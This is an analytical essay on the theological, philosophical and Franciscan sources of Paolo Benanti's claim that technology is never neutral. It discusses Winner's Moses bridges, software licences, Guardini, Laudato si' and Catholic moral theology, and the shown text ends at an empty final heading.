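# Paolo Benanti's theological and Franciscan sources for his ethics of technology

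## What does Benanti mean by saying that technology is never neutral?

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is an Italian Catholic priest, Franciscan friar and theologian who works on the ethics of technology, especially artificial intelligence. The press knows him as the AI adviser to two popes, Francis and Leo XIV. His central claim, non-neutrality, is that any technology favours some purposes, people or forms of power before anyone decides how to use it. The opposing view, probably the common-sense one, is that tools are neutral and any good or evil comes from the people who use them.

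Benanti dropped out of an engineering degree and in 1999 entered the Third Order Regular, the branch of the Franciscan family whose friars live in community under vows. He studied theology at Assisi and then moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. Moral theology is the branch of Catholic theology that uses scripture, church teaching and reason to study how people should act. His 2012 doctoral thesis was on the cyborg and the human body. The Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference*, a speaker's biography, lists him as a lecturer at the Gregorian from 2008 to 2025 and now as an associate professor at LUISS, a university in Rome. He also heads an Italian government commission on AI and the media, and in 2023 the UN secretary-general chose him for a group of 38 experts on the global governance of AI. DLD's *Paolo Benanti*, a conference profile, also lists an adjunct post at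 Seattle University.

Benanti is wary of being called an adviser. "The idea of me advising the Pope is a misunderstanding by the media," he told Heuer (2025), in *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*. He says a Vatican consultant is usually a professor whom the pope appoints to help with certain topics. The Holy See, the church's central government, brings a specific question, and the consultants write documents and discuss it. But he does meet the pope, and America Magazine quotes him as helping to "better clarify the more technical terms" for Francis.

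Benanti uses "techno-human condition" for the idea that humans have always lived through the tools they make, and "algor-ethics" for building ethical limits into the design and working of algorithms. Francis used both terms in his June 2024 address to the G7, the summit of leading industrial democracies. McLellan (2024) reported in *AI* that Francis also said in the speech that "no innovation is neutral" and called technology "a form of order in social relations and an arrangement of power", one that lets certain people act and prevents others from doing so. Heuer's interview comes with pairs of passages meant to show which of Benanti's ideas reached the speech, but the sentence on neutrality is not among them. Crediting Benanti with it is therefore an inference, though an easy one given what he had published that January.

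### A question about power

Benanti (2024) wrote in the Italian newspaper *La Stampa* that looking at technology ethically means asking what form of power a given innovation injects into society, not hunting for technology's Ten Commandments. He uses "technology" broadly, treating it as a "sociotechnical construction", so that a device and the social relations around it form a single object of study.

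His smaller examples in the article show how a device can exercise power without anyone giving an order. Drivers must obey a traffic light, but at a roundabout they regulate themselves. At Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, cleaning the men's toilets cost almost twice as much as cleaning the women's, and he argues that no written notice would have changed that. After someone drew a fly inside the bowl, men changed their behavior without any rule requiring it, and the two costs became nearly equal.

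Such a rule is harmless enough when it takes the form of a fly in a toilet bowl, but Benanti asks what would make it legitimate. He takes three conditions for law from the philosopher John Rawls: people must be able to know it, and it must be universal and general. He then applies them to the rules inside intelligent machines. Publishing the code would let everyone read the rules, but Benanti cites the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that a reader of the code still cannot be certain the program does only what the code prescribes. Benanti grants that the rules are universal but not that they are general, because only the owner of the server controls the machine. The comparison between an object and a law is loose, but it makes the claim more definite. Calling a technology non-neutral, in this sense, means treating it as rule-making and asking who made the rule.

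### Robert Moses, in Manhattan and on Long Island

The article's main example is Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Benanti calls him an architect and politician who designed Manhattan as we know it. In Benanti's account, Moses thought the best part of the city should house the best part of the population, meaning the wealthy white middle class, and planned everything from the streets to the infrastructure to bring that about.

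The claim that Moses laid out Manhattan, street by street, for one class is historically shaky. The street grid goes back to a plan of 1811, long before he was born. He did have a lot of power over the city. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (Ballon and Jackson, 2015) lists the Triborough, Whitestone and Verrazano bridges, several expressways, and a great many pools and parks among the things he built, and he also started one of the largest slum-clearance programmes in the United States.

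Benanti gives no source for the story, but the American political theorist Langdon Winner told a similar, famous one in a 1980 essay. It appeared in a journal issue, *Modern Technology*, by Baker, Brooks and colleagues (1980), and Winner later reprinted it in his own book as *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986). His Moses story takes place on Long Island, where some two hundred overpasses cross the parkways. A few had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner argued that Moses had specified the low bridges to keep buses off his roads, making it harder for the poor and Black New Yorkers who normally used public transport to reach Jones Beach, his prized public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

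Benanti attributes a whole city to a planner's prejudice but doesn't explain how the design carried it out. Winner does, by pointing to a measurement and showing whom it stops. The two men do share a conception of the subject. Winner defined politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations" and described technologies as ways of building order in the world, which is very near the wording Francis used at the G7. The resemblance suggests a debt to Winner but doesn't prove it.

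Winner then distinguished two ways an artefact can be political. One is that its design settles a dispute in a community, even though a different design was possible. The bridges were his main example. Another was Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, which spent an estimated $500,000 on new moulding machines in the 1880s. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years, but by then they had served to break the skilled workers' union.

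A technology can favor some people over others without anyone intending it. The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, saved growers five to seven dollars a ton. But it cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner makes the same point about buildings and buses that shut disabled people out of public life, mostly because their needs had long been neglected.

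He called other technologies inherently political because they require a particular pattern of authority, or at least are much more compatible with one. An atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command under any regime. Advocates of solar power make a weaker claim, that dispersed panels suit local self-government but do not require it. The design details of a bridge or a harvester are worth disputing, but redesigning a bomb will not make its management democratic, so the main decision is whether to have one at all.

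The bridge example made the essay famous, but it is the essay's weakest part. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) found that Caro's account of the bridges rested on two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who remembered measuring an overpass with a yardstick. Joerges knew of no earlier source for the motive, and he gave several reasons to doubt it. American parkways routinely excluded buses and lorries, with one exception he could find, near Washington, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. Raising the bridges would also have been expensive.

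Later historians have added evidence on both sides. City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* quotes Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York, as saying "Caro is wrong". The landscape architect in charge of the bridges told Jackson that their height was due to cost, and a bus company's 1937 timetable lists daily services from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports that Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared the original crossings on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. According to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, however, Campanella also points out that Moses's engineers copied earlier parkways in Westchester County and that the ban on buses had to do with keeping such roads park-like.

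The bridges were unusually low, but the buses they would have stopped were not allowed on those roads anyway. Moses may still have wanted low bridges to keep buses out, since a later government could repeal a ban more easily than it could rebuild two hundred overpasses, but this is only a reasonable guess.

Joerges also disagreed with Winner more broadly. Replying to critics in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (Joerges, 1999), he denied offering a definitive version of the Moses story and said that he doubted Winner's thesis for any artefact. In his view, power lies in control rights, meaning who owns a structure, who may use it and who can speak for it with authority, and hardly ever in the structure's shape. An episode in Caro's biography fits this view, because it shows how officials could keep people out by refusing permits, without needing low bridges. NYC Urbanism quotes Caro as writing that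 buses needed permits to enter the state parks, and that Black groups who chartered buses found the permits very hard to get.

The bridges are not a proven case of prejudice built into a design, and Benanti's version, set in Manhattan, is weaker evidence still. (Joerges had already listed calling Moses an architect among the distortions that appear in retellings of Winner's story.) The harvester and the inaccessible buildings remain valid examples because they don't depend on anyone's hidden motives. They show that a design can give some people advantages before anyone uses it. They don't show that technology is never neutral, because Winner wrote about many technologies and Benanti's claim covers all of them.

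### Owning the phone, licensing the software

Benanti's other regular example is a modern car such as a Tesla. It does not depend on archival evidence, and it partly answers Joerges because it is about control rights from the start. Benanti used it on 21 June 2024 at a Vatican conference on generative AI and the "technocratic paradigm", the phrase in Francis's letter *Laudato si'* for an outlook that treats everything as material to master and technical power as the measure of what is good. The buyer owns the metal, he said, but the software that makes the car run is "a license that is someone else's property", as McLellan reports. Whoever owns the software can decide "what is allowed and what is not allowed". He told another Vatican audience that month that "whoever has the software, has the power", according to Religion News Service's *Vatican conference ponders who really holds the power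 of AI* (2024).

By September 2026, the year of his book *La nuova logica del dominio*, Benanti was using a phone as his example instead of a car. Kathpress' *KI-Berater des Papstes* summarises an interview in which he told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that a phone's owner has probably paid 1,000 to 1,500 euros for a pretty square of aluminium, silicon and glass. He said that the buyer owns the hardware but only has a licence for the software, so the company can make the buyer use the phone as it wishes.

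The reasoning is that a phone's manufacturer keeps some control over it after selling it. A sale ordinarily hands over control, so once I have bought a hammer, the toolmaker has no further say in what I hit. But a phone does nothing without its code, and the buyer gets only permission to run that code, on terms the manufacturer wrote. The manufacturer can also change the code after the sale, so it continues to decide what the phone can do.

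Benanti has also made this point in terms of property law. In Madrid in January 2025, he listed an owner's three classic rights: to use a thing, to "abuse" it (in law, to consume or dispose of it) and to enjoy its fruits, or usufruct. Catholic News Agency's *Franciscan expert on artificial intelligence addresses its ethical challenges* (2025) reports him as saying that the value people produce with their devices goes to the cloud, and that people without the usufruct of things are slaves. He thinks AI takes this further by moving work from personal devices back into data centres, which he says belong to five companies. He calls what such companies hold computational power, meaning the power of those who control software, data and algorithms.

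"Slavery" is much too strong a word for the position of someone who can sell the phone. Benanti also overstated his case when he told *Welt am Sonntag* that buyers have absolutely no influence. They can switch to a competitor or, on some devices, install other software, and a legislature can override the terms of a licence. But the imbalance is real, even if buyers and legislatures can push back against it, and the legal facts of the example are not in doubt.

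A more awkward objection is that the licence is a contract, not a technology. Putting free software on the same handset shifts power to the owner without changing the hardware. Benanti can accept this because his notion of technology includes the rules and relations around a device. But it narrows his claim, because he has shown only that the phone is not neutral as companies now sell and govern it. In Winner's scheme, that puts the phone with the harvester, which people could have arranged differently, rather than with the bomb.

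In *La Stampa*, Benanti concluded that the problem lies in how we introduce the machine into a social setting and oversee it, rather than in its power. In the 2026 interview he again said that the problem was regulation, not technology. He went further with Heuer, comparing AI to the club that humans first picked up 10,000 years ago, which can be a tool or a weapon depending on culture. Taken alone, this comparison expresses the neutral-tool view he is supposed to reject. A charitable reading is that a technology can favour certain uses and still allow others, so "non-neutral" never meant "bad" or "beyond repair". Benanti does not spell this out, and the club remains a poor example for someone with his views. He is easier to follow when he adds, in *Welt am Sonntag*, that he fears the people who control AI. With a phone, the manufacturer decides who those people are before the buyer first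 uses it.

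## What does he take from Romano Guardini and "Laudato si'"?

Benanti's phone is a case of one company keeping control of one product. Nine years before the G7 speech, Pope Francis had already denied that technical products in general are neutral, in *Laudato si'* (Francis, 2015), an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) about the environment. To explain what had gone wrong with technology, Francis drew heavily on Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German priest and theologian. Benanti has written two book chapters on the encyclical. His connection to Guardini is much weaker and comes through papal texts.

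### The sailing boat and the steamship

Guardini published the *Letters from Lake Como* in a periodical between 1923 and 1925, according to Mars Hill Audio's *What is lost with labor saving devices*. In *Letters from Lake Como (II)*, Guardini (1924), a visitor from the north, described cars driving along the shore and factories springing up. He acknowledged that the local people didn't mind, because the changes gave them work and bread and allowed many who would have emigrated to stay. One man he talked to understood his distress but thought the destruction was necessary.

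Guardini compared two kinds of ship to explain what he thought was disappearing. The crew of a sailing boat master the wind and the water, but only by knowing them well and staying exposed to them. On a motor ship, as The Hedgehog Review (2024) retells the comparison, the engine makes those forces powerless, and its crew no longer need the old skills. Front Porch Republic's *An Ancient Legacy of Form* (2013) quotes Guardini on the passengers, who "eat and drink and sleep and dance" as if they lived in houses on city streets. He made the same point with the hearth and the horse-drawn plough. Both are forms of mastery, but they keep their users closer to the fire or the soil than a furnace or a tractor does.

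Guardini never fixed the point at which the closeness ends. Front Porch Republic quotes him describing "a fluid line" that people detect only long after they have passed it. This is honest, but it makes the distinction hard to apply. The distinction also depends on whom one considers, since a stoker shovelling coal worked close to fire while passengers danced a few decks above. Still, the comparison bears on whether technology is neutral, because a steamship imposes a way of living on everyone aboard, whatever their destination or reason for travelling. It does not address Benanti's concern with who gains power over whom.

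In the ninth letter, which appeared in English as *Man and Technique* (Guardini, 1994), Guardini argued that the old world was perishing and that people had to accept the new one while staying alert to whatever was destructive in it. He credited Christianity with making science and technology possible. "What we need is not less technology but more," he wrote, then corrected himself and asked for stronger, more considered and more human technology. He thought people had released forces that now threatened them as wild nature once had, and that only a new kind of humanity, with a new freedom and inwardness, could master those forces.

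### Who answers for power

A quarter of a century later, Guardini had turned from machines to power. Mosto, in *El poder. Homenaje a Romano Guardini a 40 años de su fallecimiento*, quotes a 1950 statement in which he called power the central problem of future culture, on which life and death would depend. Guardini published *The End of the Modern World* that year and its sequel, *Power* (*Power and Responsibility* in English), in 1951.

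Guardini defined power narrowly, as energy joined to a will that is aware of it and gives it a purpose. A river in flood has energy but no power in this sense, because nobody is directing it. *Poder* quotes the consequence he drew, that no power has a meaning or a value until a person becomes aware of it, decides about it and turns it into action.

Guardini's definition of power makes raw energy, such as a river's, neutral, but it still allows a finished product to be non-neutral. People decide what a machine is for before anyone buys it, so a will has already gone into it. This is an inference from the definition, which taken alone sounds like the neutral-tool view that Benanti rejects. Without the inference, Guardini's account of power would be hard to reconcile with the encyclical's denial that technology is neutral.

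Guardini thought that exercising power is part of being human, but that God has only lent people this power, so they must answer to God for how they use it. In extracts from the book, which Oasis printed as *Power as Obedience*, he complains that modern people use power ever more completely while hiding it behind words like "utility", "welfare" and "progress". His most telling example was "the anonymous business corporation". Anonymity worried him because, according to a passage quoted in *The question of technology as power in Romano Guardini*, if nobody answers "I" or "we" when someone asks who did a thing, the exercise of power begins to look like a natural phenomenon. He insisted that a person is responsible even if affairs are so disordered that no one can be held to account.

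Guardini therefore demanded power over power. He thought people who have learned to control nature must also learn to govern that control, which means asking what research and progress are for. His remedies are mostly inward. He wanted an education that teaches the young to judge for themselves, a contemplative habit in people who make decisions, and humility, which he considered a virtue of the strong. Casarella, in *Romano Guardini and the Question Concerning Technology*, likewise finds Guardini's solution in contemplation and the discipline of worship. Benanti asks who decides what the phone may do, a question Guardini thought anonymous power discouraged people from asking. But Benanti also wants regulation, and Guardini offers regulators very little help.

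### Paragraph 107

Francis cites Guardini eight times in *Laudato si'*, always from *The End of the Modern World*, and six of the citations are in the encyclical's third chapter. In paragraph 105 he repeats Guardini's complaint that people mistake every increase in power for progress, and that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". In paragraph 108 he borrows the claim that the deepest motive behind technology is neither profit nor human well-being but "a lordship over all". Paragraph 115 includes Guardini's description of the technological mind, which sees nature as raw material to hammer into shape.

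Francis describes the technocratic paradigm in paragraphs 106 to 109. People under its influence approach the world as something formless, "completely open to manipulation". He writes that human beings have always intervened in nature, but for a long time they worked with what it offered, whereas now they try to extract everything possible from it. This is close to Guardini's two ships, though Francis does not cite the *Letters*. The method of science and technology, he says, has become an "epistemological paradigm", a model of what counts as knowledge, which people apply to their own lives and to society. Few can step outside this paradigm, and Francis calls it "inconceivable" now to use technology as a mere instrument, because people who use it tend to fall under its internal logic. The same outlook dominates the economy, which accepts every technical advance for the sake of profit.

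In paragraph 107, Francis gives a social argument that technical products are not neutral. They create a framework that conditions how people live and which possibilities a society has, "along the lines dictated by the interests of certain powerful groups". A decision that looks purely technical is therefore a decision about what kind of society to build. For example, a city built for cars lets residents choose where they drive but makes it hard to live there without driving.

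Francis does not cite Guardini in that paragraph. In the passages he quotes elsewhere in the chapter, Guardini complains that modern humanity as a whole has more power than it knows how to use. Francis adds that some people hold far more of this power than others, and in paragraph 104 he identifies them as those with the knowledge and especially the money to use it. This part of the chapter is closest to Benanti. The word "dictated" is too strong, since the tomato harvester concentrated California's farms in fewer hands although its inventors did not intend this. Francis is more careful in paragraph 114, where he says only that "various intentions and possibilities are in play" from the beginning of a technical process to its end.

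### How much of this reaches Benanti

Benanti's *Curriculum vitae* (2018) lists two chapters in a 2017 volume on the encyclical, edited by Humberto Miguel Yáñez. One is about whether integral ecology, Francis's idea that the environmental and social crises are a single crisis, is a new category for bioethics done by believers. The title of the other is a question about whether technology is the problem or the solution in the ecological crisis, which suggests that Benanti had not already decided it was the problem. The subtitle describes the chapter as offering some lines of ethical discernment starting from *Laudato si'*. Discernment means judging a concrete situation by its ends and effects, not only by applying a fixed rule.

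Benanti was writing about papal teaching on technology before Francis became pope. An essay of 2011 takes up *Caritas in veritate*, the 2009 encyclical of Benedict XVI, and he returned to it in 2014. His book on the techno-human condition came out in 2016. Guardini's name appears in none of the titles on the list, though Augustine's and Benedict's do. (Titles are a poor guide to footnotes, of course.)

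The clearest link is Francis's message for the 2024 World Day of Social Communications, which was about AI. Near the start, Francis quotes a sentence from Guardini's ninth letter from Lake Como that calls for a new kind of human being. The philosopher Floridi, in *L'intelligenza artificiale è un'opportunità per la rinascita spirituale?*, uses the quotation to argue that law and ethics are not enough to direct AI and that people also need a spiritual capacity. He describes himself as agnostic, so he is glad to take the word from Guardini. The Italian version has "spirituality" where the English translation of the letter has "intelligence", so some of the line's religious tone may come from the translator. Floridi's text is one of eighteen commentaries on the message collected in a book, and Benanti wrote another. Benanti can hardly have missed the Guardini quotation, though it was Francis's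 choice and not his.

Benanti (2024) published a commentary on Pope Francis's June 2024 G7 address in the Italian Catholic newspaper *Avvenire*. He places the address in line with *Laudato si'* and presents the techno-human condition as the view of technology behind it. He writes that technology is a trace of humans' openness to what lies beyond them, to other people and to God, and that they do not make tools because they lack something. He does not mention Guardini. He comes closest to discussing the technocratic paradigm when he summarizes Francis's warning that algorithms work from numerical data and predefined categories, and so risk excluding other forms of truth.

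Oddly, Benanti also leaves out the sentence in Francis's G7 address that most resembles his own writing. Its phrase "an arrangement of power" is close to what Benanti had written in *La Stampa* that January. Both go a little further than paragraph 107 of "Laudato si'", where products serve the interests of powerful groups that already exist. In the G7 address, the technology itself determines who can do what.

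In *Avvenire*, Benanti says that AI is an instrument whose good or bad effects depend on how people use it. This is a fair enough summary of Francis, but it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 108 of *Laudato si'*, where Francis doubts that anyone can still use technology as a mere instrument. The two are compatible if "use" covers the decisions of developers and governments as well as those of the person holding the device. Benanti seems to have had this in mind when he turned the technocratic paradigm into a question about software licences at a Vatican conference that same month.

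Benanti disagrees with both Guardini and Francis about history. Guardini put the turning point in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Francis also contrasts the present with a long period in which people worked with nature. Benanti thinks humans have lived through their tools from the start, so machines did not end an earlier age of innocence. He does consider AI different from earlier tools, because it can choose for itself how to reach a goal that people have set. Because he sees no such break in history, he doesn't have to locate Guardini's fluid line between the two periods. But he also cannot borrow Guardini's reason for thinking modern technology especially dangerous, and must find one in software, data and the companies that control them.

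### Can better design cure an outlook?

Michael Hanby, who teaches religion and philosophy of science at the Catholic University of America, gives the paradigm a much more radical reading. In *The Gospel of Creation and the Technocratic Paradigm*, published in the theological journal *Communio*, Hanby (2015) treats it first of all as a way of understanding what exists. He starts from Francis Bacon, who championed experimental science in the early seventeenth century. Hanby thinks Bacon's "knowledge is power" means that we know nature *by* controlling it, not, as people usually take it, that we study nature in order to control it. On this reading, an idea counts as true when experimenters can use it to predict and manipulate things.

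Nature then begins to look like an artefact. For Aristotle, a natural thing has an end of its own, while a tool gets its end from its maker. If nature is only a machine, nothing in it has an end that could set a limit, and "natural" comes to mean only "possible". We can discover what is possible only by breaking through the present limits. According to Hanby, this is why people find it so hard to resist the idea that whatever can be done must be done, since within the paradigm refusing looks like giving up on reason.

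None of this requires greed or a villain. Hanby points out that Bacon recommended the new science in the name of charity. Hanby's own example is the smartphone, which nobody knew they needed twenty years earlier and which remade social life before anyone had time to think about it. He calls this a kind of fate, though he allows that people can still act freely within it. In Benanti's version of the phone, the owner is under the company's power. Hanby agrees that some people dominate others, but he thinks everyone ultimately serves what the technology demands, which would include the company.

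Hanby's remedy is a revival of natural philosophy and metaphysics. Without it, he expects appeals to creation to be moral "add-ons destined to be bowled over by the technological imperative", and he has less faith than Francis in the power of law. Hanby was not writing about Benanti, but algor-ethics looks very much like such an add-on. Francis's warning about algorithms, which Benanti passed on in *Avvenire* without disputing it, strengthens the objection. If algorithms miss whatever does not fit their numbers and categories, an ethical rule must also lose something when a programmer turns it into code. A hospital that corrected a program for ranking patients unfairly would still be ranking them by a score.

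Hanby's argument goes too far, however, if it means that only a new metaphysics can make any difference. In paragraph 112 Francis says that people do sometimes free themselves from the paradigm, and he gives the modest example of cooperatives of small producers that adopt less polluting methods. In paragraph 111 he warns against seeking "only a technical remedy" for each problem, which leaves room for technical remedies among others. Guardini took nearly the same position in the 1920s. He wanted a more human technology, but he thought solving technical problems would produce it only if the people doing the work also changed.

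Ethical design can therefore deal with the fault in paragraph 107 but not with the one in paragraph 106. If a legislature made manufacturers let owners run any software they liked, power would pass from the company to the buyer, but the buyer might still treat the world as raw material. Benanti's remedies suit the problem of who holds power, which is also the one he writes about most. Hanby's remedy addresses how people see the world, but it depends on many people accepting that nature has ends of its own, and he does not say what a regulator should do about phones in the meantime.

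## What do Catholic moral theology and the Franciscan tradition add?

Finding out who gains power from a technology does not settle whether they ought to have it. A company that can switch off a phone has power over the phone's owner, but a doctor also has power over a patient, and a parliament over citizens. To judge whether someone ought to have such power, Benanti relies mainly on moral theology, the subject he trained in and taught. Its influence on his work is easy to document, but the influence of Franciscan thought is much harder to show, although he is a Franciscan and journalists like to connect this to his ethics.

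Benanti has written two essays on *Caritas in veritate* and a 2012 chapter that calls the governance of technological development "a challenge for moral theology". Benedict XVI devoted the encyclical's last chapter to technology and wrote there that "technology is never merely technology", because it reveals what people aspire to. *Il valore della tecnica per lo sviluppo integrale della persona umana* discusses the encyclical alongside *Gaudium et spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 document on the Church in the modern world. The council was very open to technology, provided it respected God's plan and served the person.

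Benanti took up *Gaudium et spes* in a 2016 essay, *Ut si homo non daretur?* (roughly, "As if there were no human being?"), in which he attempted a dialogue with posthumanism, the view that technology is taking us beyond the human being as we have known it. He later described the posthuman as the idea of a humanity "defeated by its own progress" (Benanti, 2020). *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), a Vatican document by the International Theological Commission for the sixtieth anniversary of *Gaudium et spes*, also considers the council text alongside posthumanism.

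In his writing on brain technology and human enhancement, Benanti argued by 2011 that ethicists who considered only the individual patient were missing much of the problem. Laboratories and companies work with an often unstated idea of the human being, and their products change society. He therefore wanted moral reflection inside the institutions that fund and direct research. He called this governance, meaning that public bodies, firms and citizens decide together. The theologian's task was to keep asking what idea of the human being lay behind an invention, and whether the invention would lead to real human development.

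Hanby expected technology to sweep aside any morality that people merely added to it. Benanti partly answers him, because he didn't want to add morality afterwards. But Hanby could still ask where a committee would find a shared idea of the human being. Benanti's own idea was Christian. In 2013 he wrote that only Jesus can reveal man to man, which closely follows a line in *Gaudium et spes*.

He also wrote that year that nobody should present technology as "anthropologically neutral". This early version of his claim that technology is not neutral mainly concerns assumptions about human beings rather than power. For example, engineers designing an implant to improve people's moods may assume that emotional life is a flow of information that they can correct. A patient who accepts the implant accepts some of that assumption too, whoever owns the company that made it. Here Benanti is closer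 to Guardini and Hanby than when he talks about phones.

### When is power rightly held?

One of Benanti's favourite examples, which he gave to Tews (2025) in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is that a coffee roastery can use AI to find mouldy beans and an emergency department can use the same technology to choose which patients to treat. He told the Catholic magazine Omnes in January 2026 that nobody can explain how such an algorithm reaches its choices. The worst result in the roastery is some wasted coffee, he said, but whoever installs the system in a hospital gains power over sick people. He called this a problem of social justice and said that Catholic social teaching offers questions rather than answers to protect human dignity and work.

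Dignity puts a limit on such power. In Catholic teaching, it is the worth that every human being has as a creature made in God's image. Benanti held in 2013 that nobody may act on people in a way that denies or offends their dignity. With Tews, he called the ability to determine the course of one's own life a core element of dignity and compared it to the pursuit of happiness in the American Declaration of Independence. He saw nothing wrong with software that prompts diabetics to take their insulin, but software that steers people's choice of home or job worried him more. He asked whether people need a "cognitive right" to know when a machine is being used to influence them, so that they can accept or refuse the influence.

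Basing dignity on self-determination works well for adults choosing a job, but less well for many of the patients in an emergency department. An unconscious man isn't determining anything, yet his dignity is intact, and the Catholic account explains why. Benanti called self-determination only one of the core elements, so he is not committed to the view that dignity depends on it alone. But the version he offers to a secular audience leaves out the part of the Catholic account that protects the weakest people.

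The common good widens the question from the patient to everyone the system affects. *Gaudium et spes* defines it as the social conditions that allow groups and individuals to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. In Vatican media's *L'Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* (2023), Benanti uses it to distinguish innovation from development. Innovation makes something more efficient or more powerful, so the move from pistol to machine gun to atomic bomb is innovation, though nobody thinks the bomb is morally better than the pistol. Innovation becomes development only when people direct it to the common good. A hospital that treated more patients per hour would have innovated, but we would need to know who was now waiting longer to judge whether this was development.

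In 2011 he applied the same standard to research money. He wrote that less than a fifth of the world's people held over nine-tenths of its wealth, and asked whether it was right to spend scarce funds on enhancements that only a few could afford. He did not reject such research outright. Two experimental drugs intended to sharpen memory also seemed to help against memory loss in Alzheimer's disease, so research for the rich might benefit the sick. He practised discernment by considering the purpose and possible effects of the research before judging it. Dignity limited what he would accept, but he left wide room for judgment within that limit.

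That space can become so wide that almost any project fits. Benanti was most specific in 2017, when he tried to base requirements for workplace robots on the dignity of the people working beside them. He said a robot should anticipate what people intend, move in ways they can predict, adapt to their temperament and adjust its goals to theirs. His example was a robot vacuum cleaner that stops collecting dust when the people in the room have something more important to do. He called this "a sort of artificial humility" and wanted independent bodies to certify it, much as European rules require safety checks on machinery. In January 2024 he made a similar suggestion about chatbots, telling Agasso (2024) that a ChatGPT able to doubt its own answers would respect human nature far more.

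His most exact test of legitimate power, however, comes from Rawls rather than theology. According to Diocesi di Cremona's *L'uomo nell'era degli algoritmi* (2024), he told an audience in Cremona that an algorithm fails all three of Rawls's conditions. He said it is not universal, because it profiles people, although four months earlier, in *La Stampa*, he had granted that the rules inside machines are universal. Rawls's conditions test whether a rule has the form of a law, but a rule could be public and apply equally to everyone and still harm the poor. The common good adds a concern for that harm, which these conditions lack.

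### A runaway car

A moral standard with Catholic roots is hard to apply worldwide because most people aren't Catholic. Benanti addressed this difficulty in a May 2024 interview published by Religión Digital (2024), where he distinguished values, norms and principles. He thinks values cannot guide AI globally because they differ between cultures. Norms are the rules that protect values and principles. He sees principles as the best hope for a global agreement.

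Benanti then imagined an out-of-control car that will kill one person if it turns left and two if it turns right. Everyone involved may value life, but deciding which way the car should go takes a principle, that of minimising harm. He also listed transparency, reliability and the protection of the weakest as maxims for AI.

The example is odd because the value of life is the one thing in it that every culture is supposed to share. Benanti's point seems to be that people can agree on how to act without agreeing on why. This happened with the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 list of six principles signed by the Catholic Church, Microsoft and IBM, and later by Muslim, Jewish and other religious leaders. But Benanti admitted to Tews that putting the list into practice is a very different matter. Companies and churches can also endorse "transparency" while meaning different things by it.

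Minimising harm is also more disputed than Benanti's car example suggests. In 2017 he had used a similar case and credited it to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who in 1967 described a runaway tram that would kill either five people or one. She agreed that the driver should steer towards the one. But she imagined another case, in which doctors could save several patients by killing one person for medical use, and nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong. The tram driver will kill somebody either way, whereas the doctors can avoid killing anyone. So the principle holds for Benanti's car but not for every choice between a larger and a smaller number of deaths.

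Catholic moral theology has long insisted that the end does not justify the means. In *Veritatis splendor*, his 1993 encyclical on morality, John Paul II rejected the idea that good consequences can justify any act whatever. The earliest item on Benanti's list, from 2006, is about that encyclical and Augustine. Benanti invoked the same principle when he told Vatican media that AI needs wide ethical guardrails because it chooses its own means. For a machine that pursues goals, this principle is probably more important than ones that are much easier to get everyone to sign.

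### Franciscans in the family

Benanti claims Franciscan predecessors. In the Religión Digital interview he named Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century English friar, as one of the order's great scientists, and cited Ramon Llull, whose *Ars Magna* he connected to computing through Leibniz's logic. He used them to show that a friar may study machines, since reason is a gift from God. Neither supplies an argument about power. He also told La Civiltà Cattolica, a Jesuit journal, that belonging to a Church and an order that have lived through earlier upheavals helps him see what is new in AI and what isn't.

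This is a modest claim about perspective. No title on Benanti's publication list up to 2018 mentions Francis of Assisi, Franciscan poverty or any medieval Franciscan, though two early pieces appeared in a journal of the Third Order Regular. A friar could still absorb Franciscan ideas without writing about them.

The idea that readers most readily attribute to Benanti, kinship with all creatures, comes from the *Canticle of the Creatures*, which Francis composed around 1225, when he was ill and nearly blind. In it he praises God with Brother Sun, Sister Moon, Brother Wind, Sister Water, Brother Fire and Sister Mother Earth. Scholars still argue over the word *per*, which could mean that Francis praises God for the creatures or that the creatures themselves praise him. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana quotes the Franciscan writer Leclerc, who found in the poem a communion with God "through things".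 On any of these readings, the poem treats water as a relative and not just a resource, which puts it at odds with the technocratic paradigm. But the poem mentions no tools, and its idea of kinship is easier to extend to the metals in a phone than to the phone itself.

The journalist Panettiere (2023) introduced an interview with Benanti by remarking that for him it was a short step from sister moon to brother algorithm. That phrase is Panettiere's own, and "Sister Artificial Intelligence" comes from the fashion designer Brunello Cucinelli, in *St Francis and Sister Artificial Intelligence*. When Panettiere asked for ethical criteria, Benanti gave prudence, transparency and the common good, and cited *Gaudium et spes*.

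Benanti comes closest to the Canticle when he tells Vatican media that fraternity and care for our common home could be the Church's special contribution to the debate on AI. The connection is indirect, since he credits both themes to Pope Francis, who took the title *Laudato si'* from the poem's refrain. In the same interview he criticizes AI's consumption of rare earths and electricity because the poorest countries may bear the burden, which is an argument about justice between nations rather than kinship with the earth.

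### The maker's idea

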